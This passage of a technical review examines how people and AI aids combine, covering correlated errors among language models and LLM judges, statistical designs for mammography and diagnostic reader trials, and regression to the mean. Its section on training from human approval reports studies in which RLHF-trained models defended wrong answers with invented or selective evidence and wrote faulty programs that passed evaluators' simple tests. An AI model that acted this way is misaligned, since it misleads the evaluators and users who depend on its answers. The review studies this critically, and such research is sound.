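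People often had little to do on Gemini's smaller questions. Gemini had already answered 96% of the ones on cultural knowledge, so people mostly reviewed its work. Shi and colleagues suggest giving raters evidence without the model's verdict, which led people to rely on the model more appropriately in an earlier study by Jain and colleagues.

### Choosing between two answers

A system can collect the person's and the model's answers separately and choose one, instead of showing the person the model's answer. Shi and colleagues tested this with 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pair of judges. Even when they used the test results to pick the best rule for choosing between answers in each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better judge.

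That is a demanding standard, because nobody knows in advance which judge will be better on a new dataset. Across all the test questions, the best rule for combining Sonnet with unaided people beat Sonnet alone by only 0.9 points out of a possible 12.1.

Most of the rules used the model's stated confidence, or how often its five answers agreed, to choose the answer that seemed more reliable. Sonnet's stated confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones moderately well, with an AUC of 0.73. But a model that is systematically wrong about a question will give the same wrong answer every time and seem certain. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 questions that people got right, and the rule kept Sonnet's answer on all of them.

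Another approach had a language model read each question and decide whether a person or an AI system should answer it. This approach and the rule based on agreement both missed the same 59% or so of the useful human corrections on unsafe tasks, deceptive messages and suspicious actions, which are some of the most important questions for safety. On the other five datasets, they both missed only 3–4%.

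Some patterns might still support a better rule. Each cultural knowledge question has four proposed answers to mark true or false. When Sonnet and people disagreed, people were right in 96 of 119 cases where Sonnet marked more than one answer true, and Sonnet was right in 133 of 153 cases where it marked exactly one. However, 93% of these questions had exactly one true answer, so a rule based on this pattern might only exploit how the dataset's makers wrote the questions.

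### Multiplying miss rates

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) makes a simpler argument for combining people and AI systems. It responds to LabSafety Bench, a test of how well language models recognise hazards in scientific laboratories. The paper introducing the test concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy because none passed 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Radpour objects that a model does not work alone in a laboratory. If a researcher misses 20% of hazards and a model misses 40%, both miss the same hazard only 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of the time, so even a weak model would prevent most of the researcher's oversights.

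The multiplication assumes independent errors. If the person misses a share a of hazards, the model misses a share b, and their errors have correlation φ, the formula becomes

P(both miss) = ab + φ √(a(1 − a) b(1 − b))

The next table applies the correlation of 0.41 from Shi and colleagues to Radpour's three examples.

| Example | Person misses | Model misses | Both miss if independent | Both miss if correlation is 0.41 |
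|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20% | 40% | 8.0% | 16.0% |
| Average model | 20% | 30% | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Average model, tired person | 50% | 30% | 15.0% | 24.4% |

In the first example, the model reduces missed hazards by 4 percentage points instead of 12. The true correlation for laboratory hazards could be higher or lower than 0.41, which comes from different questions and includes false alarms as well as misses. That figure is probably too high for the tired person. Radpour's case for independence is that a language model does not get tired or stop noticing a familiar danger. This is a good reason to expect a second check to catch lapses, but a weaker reason to expect the model to catch hazards that even a well-rested researcher would not recognise.

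The calculation also assumes that people act on every correct warning. The assisted committees still failed on 16% of the questions that Sonnet got right, and readers in the UK mammography trial avoided only about a ninth of the misses that correct prompts could have prevented. Radpour treats false alarms as an inconvenience, but people who see many of them may start to dismiss correct warnings too.

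Radpour acknowledges most of these conditions, including that the errors must be weakly correlated and that people must be willing to act on the warnings. The paper describes uncritical deference to wrong output as the most dangerous situation, and it recommends tests that measure joint detection, error correlation and people's response to warnings. Its objection to a fixed accuracy threshold is also sound, because even with a correlation of 0.41, the weak model would prevent a fifth of the hazards that the person misses. But the projected gains should not guide a decision to deploy a model until someone has measured the correlation.

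### Errors that language models share

Replacing the human judge with a second language model would be cheaper, but different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

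Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for company and design. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

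similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were independent. Adjusting for it matters because accurate models often agree by both being right. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with their accuracy.

Shared difficulty does not seem to be the main reason, because models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. Mistakes in answer keys could contribute, since the most accurate models would tend to give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong. The models in both studies are now old, but Sonnet and Gemini's correlation of 0.60 suggests that the problem persists.

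Shared errors also bias a model's judgement of other models. If the judge would give the same wrong answer as the model it is grading, it marks that answer correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. In the study by Goel and colleagues, a model from the Qwen family gave a smaller Qwen model a score of 71% and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Judges gave similar models higher scores even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

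Adding more judges helps less than it appears to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models used as judges. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. With ten judges this gives about 3.5, and with a hundred judges at the same correlation it would give only 4.6. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis had ignored shared errors.

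The causes of these correlated errors are still unclear. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found that their errors were correlated too. It lists similar training, overly literal reading and unstated grading conventions among the possible causes, but its data cannot distinguish between them. Goel and colleagues did not establish what makes models more alike either.

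### Training on human approval

Training can also make a model's errors harder for people to catch. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is then trained to get high predicted ratings. Raters are meant to reward correct answers, but they can only reward answers that look correct to them, so the training can reward errors they miss.

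Suppose evaluators approve every right answer and every wrong answer whose error they fail to catch. Then

approval rate = P(right) + P(wrong and not caught)

If a model gets 60 answers in 100 right and evaluators catch 30 of its 40 errors, they approve the other 70 answers. Approval would rise to 80 if the model corrected ten of the caught errors, or if those ten became hard enough to notice that evaluators missed them. In the second case, the model fails as often as before, so m(x) in the sequential model stays the same, but people are more likely to fail with it, so w(x) rises.

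Evaluators seem to miss errors in fluent writing. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), they struggled to detect contradictions in language models' answers and rarely penalised a model for offering related information when it could not answer their question.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this effect of training, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used RLHF to train small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then gave 35 people three minutes to check each answer, and 10 students ten minutes to check each program.

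Training the models raised evaluators' approval of their answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the answers were right. In one version of the story task, evaluators approved 46.7% of the models' wrong answers before training and 70.2% after. The share of faulty programs they approved rose by 18.3 points. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run.

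Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for this experiment. The code cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information to answer about 87% of the questions. The model that predicted ratings was not given the stories, so it could reward persuasive arguments but could not check whether they were true. When they fixed these problems and used a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

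They then shortened the stories again but kept the newer model. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the predicted rating rose, so the original result depended on more than the shortened stories. They repeated only one version of the story task and did not have people check the answers. The programming task had a milder form of the same problem, with about a third of the descriptions cut short, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the result there.

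Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of it posted on the forum LessWrong. They argued that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that withholding the story from the model that stood in for human evaluators during training simulates evaluators who have no time to check it. But the people in their own study could consult the story for three minutes, so they had more information than the model did.

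Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but their results suggest that the effect of this incentive depends on how well the evaluator can check the answers. When the evaluator could check an answer against the story, becoming more accurate was an effective way for the model to gain approval. Misleading errors are therefore most likely to survive training on tasks that are hard to check, and users will also tend to miss errors on those tasks.

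This could be one reason that different models share errors. If developers train their models on the approval of similar evaluators, the models may all keep the errors that those evaluators miss. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models were more similar to each other, and that this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which often involves human ratings. This finding fits the explanation, but such training also changes models in many other ways.

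## Estimating dependence and covariance from trial data

Researchers designed most of the trials in earlier sections to compare average accuracy, so anyone who wants the quantities in the sequential model has to calculate them from published totals. A trial planned with the model in mind could estimate them directly.

These estimates are easy to compute but hard to interpret. Aids tend to be wrong about cases that are also hard for readers, so readers will do worse when the output is wrong even if they ignore it. Having the same readers judge the cases without the aid solves part of this problem. Solving the rest requires showing correct output to some readers and incorrect output to others on the same case, which few experimenters have done.

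### The procedure

1. Divide the cases into classes before anyone sees the results, using recorded features such as the type of tumour. Readers need not be able to see these features, but someone must know how common each class is in ordinary use.
2. Run the aid on every case. The share it gets wrong in each class estimates m(x).
3. Have every reader judge every case with and without the aid, in random order, with enough time between the two sessions to forget the films.
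4. In each class, calculate how often aided readers fail when the aid is right, r(x), and when it is wrong, w(x). Then calculate how often unaided readers fail on the same two sets of cases, u_right(x) and u_wrong(x). The average of these last two, weighted by the number of cases in each set, is u(x).
5. Calculate t(x) = w(x) − r(x) for each class, and then the covariance term.
6. Repeat the calculation on resampled data to get confidence intervals.
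7. Replace the trial's case mix with the field's and calculate everything again.

The covariance term in step 5 is the average of the product minus the product of the averages:

cov(m, t) = Σ p(x) m(x) t(x) − [Σ p(x) m(x)] [Σ p(x) t(x)]

Step 6 uses *bootstrapping*. A computer draws new sets of readers and cases at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and recalculates every quantity. It does this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results for each quantity gives its confidence interval.

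Resampling must cover cases as well as readers, because 50 readings of one film contain much less information than single readings of 50 films. Alberdi and colleagues (2005) give an interval of 0.558 to 0.630 for w in the UK trial. This interval treats the 749 readings as independent, but they cover only 15 cancers. If the miss rates of those 15 vary as much as those of all 60 cancers in the trial, with a standard deviation of about 0.3, the interval should be roughly 0.43 to 0.76, and recruiting more readers would hardly narrow it.

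Only r(x), w(x) and u(x) need readers to estimate. A developer can estimate m(x) by running the aid on thousands of stored films whose outcomes are known, and screening records show how common each class is. The developer can therefore combine a small reader trial with a large archive, as long as both use the same classes.

Step 7 assumes that the trial's estimates for each class also apply in the field. Strigini and colleagues note that this assumption is safe if all the cases in a class have the same m, r and w, but that weaker conditions are enough. One is that the trial's cases in each class are a random sample of the field's cases in that class. A class may then contain both easier and harder cases, because the mixture is the same in the trial and the field. The UK trial's researchers deliberately selected easy and difficult cancers, so their sample does not meet this condition.

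### Classes that mix easy and hard cases

The dependence index and the covariance term both depend on how finely the analysts divide the cases. The next table shows two analyses of the same trial, using the earlier invented example of easy and difficult cancers.

| Classes in the analysis | E[r] | E[m] E[t] | Covariance term | Reader fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.176 | 0.060 | 0 | 0.235 |
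| Two | 0.192 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.235 |

Both analyses give the same total failure rate, apart from rounding. With one class, the covariance must be zero, but the dependence index is 0.43, compared with an average of 0.13 with two classes. Using one class makes readers seem to follow the aid closely, when much of the pattern comes from difficult cancers that both miss. It also overstates the benefit of improving the aid, predicting that a perfect aid would cut misses to 17.6% when they would fall only to 19.2%.

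Finer classes reduce this error, but analysts can never be sure that they have divided the cases finely enough. The unaided readings provide a check, because the dependence index is the sum of three differences:

t(x) = [u_wrong(x) − u_right(x)] + [u_right(x) − r(x)] + [w(x) − u_wrong(x)]

The first bracket is the gap that exists without the aid, which can only reflect difficulty. The second is the benefit of right output and the third is the harm of wrong output. With all the cancers in the UK trial in one class, this gives

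0.470 = 0.431 + 0.016 + 0.023

Over 90% of the apparent dependence existed before readers saw any prompts. Alberdi and colleagues' test of the remaining 0.039, which uses one value per cancer, implies a confidence interval of roughly 0 to 0.08. The interval would be somewhat wider if it allowed for other readers responding differently.

Among the trial's healthy patients, readers using the aid had a false recall rate 0.103 higher when its output was wrong than when it was right. When readers worked without the aid, the gap between these two kinds of cases was 0.034. The difference is 0.069, so readers responded more to the aid's output on healthy patients than on patients with cancer.

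A trial with only aided readings does not allow this subtraction. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, readers used an aid to re-read films from 315 women with cancer and 861 without. They were much more likely to recall patients whose films had prompts (p < 0.001). The prompts may have influenced them, or the software may have marked features that readers would have found suspicious anyway.

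Counting how often people agree with wrong advice does not by itself measure the advice's influence, because some people would have made the same mistake on their own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a trial in which doctors saw an AI system's suggestions throughout each consultation, so the researchers could not observe anyone changing their mind. They instead measured how often a doctor's first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion. Estimating the system's influence from this count requires comparing it with the same count for unaided doctors.

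### The output that readers did not see

Even with unaided readings, the UK trial lacks half the information needed for t(x). Each reader has two possible decisions for each cancer, one after a correct prompt and one after a missing prompt. The *causal dependence index* is the average difference in failure between the two decisions. But the software produced only one output for each film, so nobody knows how readers would have judged a missed cancer if the aid had marked it.

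We can work out how much this matters by assuming only that readers never miss more cancers with a correct prompt than they would alone, and never miss fewer when the prompt is absent.

| Cancers | Fail after correct prompt | Fail after missing prompt | Causal dependence index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the aid | 0.124 (observed) | 0.140 to 1 | 0.016 to 0.876 |
| Missed by the aid | 0 to 0.571 | 0.594 (observed) | 0.023 to 0.594 |

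The average over all 60 cancers could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.81, so the data alone say very little about it.

The estimate of 0.039 is good for the unmarked cancers only if correct prompts would have reduced misses by 1.6 percentage points, as they did for the marked ones. There is no strong reason to expect this, because unaided readers missed only 14% of the marked cancers, which left little room for improvement, but 57% of the unmarked ones. If correct prompts would have reduced the odds of a miss by the same proportion in both groups, the index for the unmarked cancers would be 0.057. It would be much higher if readers had overlooked most of these tumours and would have recognised them if prompted.

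The 0.039 could also have a cause unrelated to whether the output was right. Having any aid might make readers do slightly better on easy films and slightly worse on hard ones, for instance by changing how they divide their time. A general change in readers' willingness to recall patients is a less likely cause, because misses fell on the marked cancers and rose on the others.

### Right and wrong output on the same cases

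Experimenters can remove this uncertainty by preparing three versions of each case, with right output, wrong output and no output, and randomly assigning them to readers. In a trial with 60 cancers and 30 readers, each reader could judge 20 cancers in each version, with versions rotated so that 10 readers see each version of each cancer. Averaging the results within each version then gives estimates of r(x), w(x) and u(x) for the same cancers, so case difficulty cannot explain the differences between them.

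*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared doctors who saw correct output with doctors who saw planted errors, but had no group that worked without output. Because the trial assigned doctors to the two groups at random, the dependence index of about 0.29 calculated earlier from the raw averages is a causal estimate. The adjusted difference of 18.3 points implies an index of about 0.37, with a confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.53.

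Both estimates assume that the planted errors did not affect the three cases where everyone got correct advice. A doctor who caught an error might have trusted the correct advice less, and the calculation would then overstate how much of the difference came from the wrong advice. Separate results for the two sets of cases would show whether this happened.

The estimates are also averages over all the doctors who were offered advice, including the roughly 30% who, according to NEJM Clinician, did not consult ChatGPT. If the offer made no difference to those doctors, the index for the others was between about 0.41 and 0.52.

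Zheng and colleagues' mammography experiment comes closer to the full design. Seven radiologists read films without prompts and under four conditions that combined two rates of missing prompts with two rates of false prompts. The effects of missing and false prompts can therefore be separated, but seven radiologists are too few for precise estimates in several classes.

Other experimenters have inserted tumours into images of healthy breasts. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, the computer placed one of four tumours at random on a mammogram that had originally shown no cancer. Some tumours were harder to see because the surrounding tissue was denser, but this happened in every condition. Each tumour had to be clearly distinguishable once a person looked directly at it, so such experiments can show whether prompts help people notice a tumour, but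 not whether they help people classify a doubtful one.

If every participant sees the planted errors on the same cases, differences in accuracy may reflect how hard those cases are as well as the effect of the advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections from 21 images. A made-up AI system was right about 18 of the images and wrong about three. Participants' overall accuracy rose from 64% without the system to 75% with it, and with it they did much better on the 18 images than on the three. But they had also done better on the 18 before they saw any advice. The gap grew with the advice, which suggests that people followed it, but measuring only the gap with advice would have overstated how much they relied on it.

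In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, 22 doctors judged 16 written cases, and a randomly chosen half saw an AI system's list of ten possible diagnoses. The list included the correct diagnosis in eight cases and omitted it in the other eight, so the trial has plenty of failures as well as an unaided group. But each case had only one output, as in the UK trial.

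An experiment that assigns errors at random cannot by itself provide the covariance term, because the experimenters decide how often the aid fails. They need to take m(x) from the real aid's results on stored cases and combine it with t(x) from the experiment, class by class. The planted errors should also resemble the aid's real ones, because implausible errors are easier to reject and would make t(x) look too low.

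### Regression to the mean

When analysts have no recorded features to define their classes, they may sort cases or readers by their unaided results. If they then compare those same unaided results with the aided ones, regression to the mean will bias the comparison. This happened in Yu and colleagues' radiology data when they used the same patients for both measurements.

For cases, this bias would make prompts seem to help with hard cancers and hinder with easy ones. Some cancers look hard because several readers happened to overlook them in the unaided session, and fewer readers would overlook them the next time even if the aid did nothing. Similarly, if every unaided reader found a cancer, its detection rate can fall in the next session but cannot rise. The UK trial showed the opposite pattern, with prompts seeming to help with easier cancers and hinder with harder ones, so this bias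 cannot have produced it.

The bias is also small, because each cancer's difficulty is averaged over 50 readers. Eighteen of the cancers were found by every unaided reader, and aided readers missed these only four times in about 900 readings.

For readers, the bias favours the reported pattern, because luck probably contributed to the six best readers' unaided scores. Povyakalo and colleagues reply that the correlation between readers' ability scores and their unaided sensitivity was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), so they do not believe regression to the mean had much influence.

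This reply is weak. A p-value of 0.08 with 50 readers does not rule out a relationship, and sensitivity is one of the two components of the ability score. More importantly, the size of the bias depends on how much of each score was luck. Two measurements from the same session cannot show how much was luck, because the same luck affects both.

A better guide is how often readers changed their decisions between the two sessions. They changed 422 of 2,988 decisions about cancers and 1,083 of 5,986 about healthy patients. If all these changes were due to chance, chance would account for about a third of the variance in ability scores. The six best readers scored about 0.13 above average, so about 0.045 of that would be due to chance. The miss rates for the 15 harder cancers suggest that about half of the chance effect on cancers came from those cases. If so, chance would have raised the six readers'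 unaided sensitivity on them by about 0.05.

On this rough calculation, regression to the mean explains about 0.05 of the reported fall of 0.145, or about a third. The rest is still larger than any average effect in the trial. But the confidence interval for the fall had a lower limit of 0.034, so subtracting 0.05 leaves a range that includes zero.

Analysts can avoid this problem by using separate data for sorting and for comparison, as Yu and colleagues did. They can rank readers by their unaided results on half of the cases, measure the effect of the aid on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two results. To sort cases, they can measure difficulty with half of the readers and the aid's effect with the other half. Scores from half the data are less precise, so some readers and cases will end up in the wrong group. These errors tend to make real differences between groups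 look smaller, but they do not create false ones.

### Too few failures, and the cost of adding more

A good aid makes few errors, so a trial of it will have little data on w(x). Halving the width of the interval around 0.039 would require about four times as many cancers, including 60 that the aid missed. If 6 in 1,000 screened women have cancer and the aid misses 10% of those cancers, researchers would have to screen about 100,000 women to find 60 that the aid missed. Dividing the cancers into classes would require screening even more women.

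Trials use selected films with a high share of cancers, or plant errors in the output. Both can change how the people reading the films behave. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) provides evidence that a high share of cancers has this effect. Over nine months, the researchers added films from 50 women with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later judged the same 100 cases as one set, so half of what they saw was cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in ordinary work than in this set.

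Miss rates measured in a trial where cancers are common are therefore probably lower than in the field. The effect on t(x), a difference between two miss rates, is less clear. If people stop searching early when targets are rare, a correct prompt could help more in the field, because it would direct them to a place they had not examined.

A screening service could also use the method of Evans and colleagues. It would insert stored films into its normal work, show some readers correct output from the aid and others incorrect output, and estimate t(x) where cancer is as rare as usual. Alberdi and colleagues proposed something similar to remind readers that the aid makes mistakes, and the same cases could be used for measurement. But at the hospital study's rate of about 11 inserted films a month, collecting enough data for several classes would take years. The service would also need to ensure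 that no real patient was affected.

People who notice many planted errors may also lose trust in the aid and stop relying on it, which would make t(x) lower in the experiment than in ordinary use. Dratsch and colleagues tried to build trust by starting with a run of correct suggestions, but 30% of the later ones were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against generalising the results directly to practice.

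How participants use an aid also depends on what experimenters tell them about it. According to *The message matters*, earlier work by Kunar and Watson found that people searched more thoroughly and relied less on an aid when told it was more fallible. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* varied both the aid's accuracy and whether people knew about it, so researchers can study the two influences separately. Researchers who want to predict behaviour in the field should give participants the same information about the aid that real users get. They can also compare responses early and late in the session to see whether reliance changed as errors accumulated.

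### Equations chosen after seeing the data

Analysts can fit an equation that lets the aid's effect vary smoothly with difficulty and ability, instead of dividing cases into classes. This uses the data more efficiently, but the result can depend on which equation they choose.

Povyakalo and colleagues' stepwise procedure chose among nine possible terms, which allow 512 different equations. At each step it added or removed a term to reduce

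AIC = deviance + 2 × number of parameters

where *deviance* measures how badly the equation fits the data. The second part is the penalty for complexity. The researchers report that every term in the final equations was statistically significant. But the procedure had kept those terms because they fitted well, so ordinary significance tests exaggerate the evidence for them.

The procedure also included the cube of difficulty and the square of ability in the equation for the unaided session but not in the one for the aided session. Some of the aid's estimated impact may therefore reflect which terms happened to pass the threshold in each session.

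The researchers checked that both equations fitted the data adequately and found a similar pattern when they modelled changes in decisions directly. These checks make a gross error less likely, but they used the same readings as the main analysis, so they cannot show whether the pattern would appear in new ones.

It would be safer to choose the equation in advance and fit it to both sessions at once, with terms for the aid's effect. If the analysis has to be exploratory, a *permutation test* can show how easily chance would produce such a pattern. For each reader, a computer decides at random whether to swap the labels "aided" and "unaided". It then repeats the whole analysis, including choosing the terms, ranking the readers and setting the dividing lines. If the aid makes no difference, the swapped data are as plausible as the real data. After many repetitions, the analyst counts how often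 a group appears to do at least 0.145 worse. Because the test repeats every step, it also allows for regression to the mean.

### What causal frameworks add

Statisticians have developed methods for a harder setting, in which the correct answer is known only for some cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, who decide whether to release an arrested person without payment or demand cash bail. In randomly selected cases, the judge saw a recommendation and scores for the risk that the person would miss a court date or commit a new crime. If the judge demands bail, nobody learns what the person would have done if released without payment, which is known as the *selective labels problem*.

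Randomisation gets around part of this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and an unknown number in each would have behaved well if released. That number should be about the same in both groups. If judges release 500 of these people without the scores and 520 with them, the scores have prevented about 20 needless demands for bail. The researchers can therefore estimate the change in errors without knowing the error rate of either group.

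The scores influenced the judges but did not significantly improve their decisions. Judges agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they could not see it and 75.5% when they could. The experiment had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated upper and lower limits for how it would have done. The limits were narrow enough to show that it would have made more errors than the judges in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes, largely because it recommended bail too often.

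The same reasoning applies to dependence on the aid. The algorithm produces a recommendation for every case, whether or not the judge sees it, so for each recommendation researchers can compare the cases where the judge saw it with the cases where the judge did not. The comparison shows how many errors the aid prevented when it was right and how many it caused when it was wrong, as shares of all cases. It does not give r(x), w(x) or u(x), because the total number of cases on which the aid was wrong remains unknown. Breast screening has a similar problem, since cancers that nobody detects at screening may never be discovered.

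The framework also makes two assumptions explicit. The first is that showing the aid's output affects the outcome only through the decision, so arrested people must not know whether the judge saw a score. The second is that showing the output in one case does not affect decisions in others. This is doubtful for an aid that people learn from, because a reader who has come to expect prompts may search differently when there are none. Assigning the aid by reader or by period of work, instead of by case, would reduce this problem but require more readers.

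Two further features would improve analyses of reader trials. Ben-Michael and colleagues measure the cost of errors as

share of false negatives + ℓ × share of false positives

where ℓ is the cost of a false positive relative to a false negative. They then find the values of ℓ for which the aid is clearly better or worse, so readers of the study can apply their own view of the costs. They also use *cross-fitting*, in which the computer fits its prediction models on one part of the data and applies them to another, then rotates the parts. This is a general form of the remedy for regression to the mean.

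*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier paper on the same experiment, uses *principal stratification*. This method groups cases by what would happen under each possible decision, although only one decision is made in each case. Some people would commit a crime only if released, some would commit one either way, and some would not commit one at all. An aid that leads judges to demand bail does good only in the first group. Estimating effects for these groups, which cannot be observed directly, requires stronger assumptions than the later method does.

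The causal dependence index has the same structure. It is the share of readers who would fail on a case only after wrong output, minus the share who would fail only after right output, perhaps because a prompt distracts them. Randomising whether the output is right or wrong identifies this difference, but not either share on its own.

### What each design can identify

| Design | Example | Can estimate | Cannot estimate |
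|---|---|---|---|
| Aided readings only, with the aid's own errors | Study of prompt size | m, r, w | u, or how much of t is due to difficulty |
| Same cases with and without the aid, with its own errors | UK mammography trial | m, r, w, u; benefit of right output and harm of wrong output on the cases where each occurred | Causal t, except within wide limits |
| Errors planted on fixed cases, with unaided readings | Ear images | r, w, u for those cases | Causal t; m for a real aid |
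| Right and wrong output assigned at random on the same cases | Doctors using ChatGPT | r, w, causal t | u; m for a real aid |
| Right, wrong and no output assigned at random on the same cases | Closest is Zheng and colleagues' experiment | r, w, u, causal t, benefit, harm | m and the covariance term, without data on a real aid |
| Aid shown at random in real work, with some correct answers unknown | Bail decisions | Change in the number of errors when the aid is right and when it is wrong | m, r, w, u and causal t, except within limits |

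## Choosing which cases a developer should improve

Developers can seldom fix all of an aid's failures at once. If they aim for the lowest average failure rate, they will fix whichever failures are most common or easiest to fix. In the sequential model, a failure of the aid matters only to the extent that it makes the reader fail too, which leads to a different choice.

Later researchers have trained or designed aids to improve the joint performance of person and machine. This approach is sound in principle, but the evidence of gains is uneven, and some of the methods have never been tested with real users.

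### The ranking rule

In the sequential model, each class of cases adds p(x) [r(x) + m(x) t(x)] to the reader's failure rate. If a developer lowers the aid's failure rate in one class by an amount D and nothing else changes, the reader's overall failure rate falls by

gain = p(x) t(x) D

The developer should start with the class that offers the largest gain per unit of cost. Since p(x) D is the share of all cases on which the aid stops failing, t(x) is the number of reader failures prevented for each aid failure removed. In the earlier two-class example, t is 0.04 for easy cancers and 0.50 for difficult ones, so removing one aid failure on a difficult cancer prevents as many reader failures as removing 12 or 13 on easy ones.

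Strigini and colleagues use the example to compare two upgrades, each of which cuts the aid's failures in one class by 90%. The next table gives the results per 1,000 cancers in the field.

| Upgrade | Aid failures removed | Reader's misses prevented | Aid's average failure rate | Reader's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10.4% | 0.189 |
| Easy cancers | 57 | 2 | 4.7% | 0.187 |
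| Difficult cancers | 37 | 18 | 6.7% | 0.171 |

The upgrade for difficult cancers prevents about eight times as many misses as the other upgrade, although only a tenth of cancers are difficult. A buyer who compared the two upgraded aids by average accuracy would choose the one that prevents fewer misses.

The shares p(x) must come from field data. With the trial's case mix, where difficult cancers are twice as common as in the field, the upgrade for difficult cancers would look about 18 times as good as the other upgrade.

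Most of the eightfold advantage comes from the size of the cut. Reducing failures to a tenth removes 37 percentage points from the aid's failure rate on difficult cancers but only 6 on easy ones, because the aid failed less often on those to begin with. Removing a single percentage point would still do more good on difficult cancers, but only 1.4 times as much.

### When the ranking reverses

Difficult cancers might make up less than the 10% of all cancers assumed in the example. With tenfold cuts, the upgrade for difficult cancers remains better until their share falls to about 1.3%. With equal cuts in percentage points, the other upgrade becomes better once that share falls below 7.4%, which is not far from the example's 10%.

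Improvement might also cost more in the difficult class. The tenfold cut there is the better investment only if it costs less than about eight times as much as the cut on easy cancers. A ratio that high is plausible. If 6 in 1,000 screened women have cancer, a developer must collect films from about 19,000 women to get 100 new easy cancers for training, and from about 170,000, or nine times as many, to get 100 difficult ones. Archives of old films would reduce the difference, but the algorithm may also need more examples to learn the difficult class.

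The most serious problem is an inflated t(x) in a class that mixes easier and harder cases. Suppose the difficult class has two equal halves. In one half, the aid marks every cancer, and readers miss 31% of them. In the other, it leaves 82% of cancers unmarked, and readers miss 90% of all cancers in that half, whether or not the aid marks them. A trial that combined the halves would give the example's values of m = 0.41, r = 0.40, w = 0.90 and t = 0.50. The developer would expect the tenfold cut to prevent 18 misses in 1,000 cancers, but it would prevent none.

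The UK mammography trial shows how large the error could be. Its single-class index of 0.470 suggests that a perfect aid would prevent about 118 misses per 1,000 cancers, but it would prevent only about 10 if readers' actual response was 0.039. The trial does not rule out a much larger gain, so a developer should run an experiment that varies the aid's output on the same cases before investing heavily.

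Even a reliable t(x) averages over every case the aid fails on within a class. An upgrade will probably fix the easiest of these cases first, and readers may depend on the aid less for them than for the rest. The newer version of Transpara, which improved only on cancers that radiologists had found, may be an example.

### False alarms, adaptation and the floor

The calculation so far leaves out the side effects of the improvement. Making an aid more sensitive usually produces more false prompts, which Strigini and colleagues warn could make the aid useless.

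This rough calculation assumes 6 cancers per 1,000 women screened. At that rate, preventing 18 misses per 1,000 cancers means finding one more cancer for every 9,000 women screened. If the developer does this by making the aid more sensitive, more healthy women may get false prompts. In the UK trial, a false prompt was estimated to raise a healthy patient's chance of recall by about 7 percentage points. If one more healthy woman in 100 got a false prompt, readers would therefore recall about 6 more healthy women for each extra cancer found. If 10 more in 100 did, they would recall about 60. Making the aid better at recognising difficult tumours would find more cancers without these extra recalls, but it is harder than changing a setting.

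Readers may also adapt to the new aid. Small drops in their attention can cancel the benefit, because attention affects every case while the upgrade affects only some. If readers relaxed and the share of all cancers they missed rose by 2 percentage points, the whole gain from the better upgrade would disappear. A rise of about 0.2 points would cancel the gain from the upgrade on easy cancers. For reasons given earlier, readers are unlikely to notice that an aid misses fewer cancers, but the maker may well tell them.

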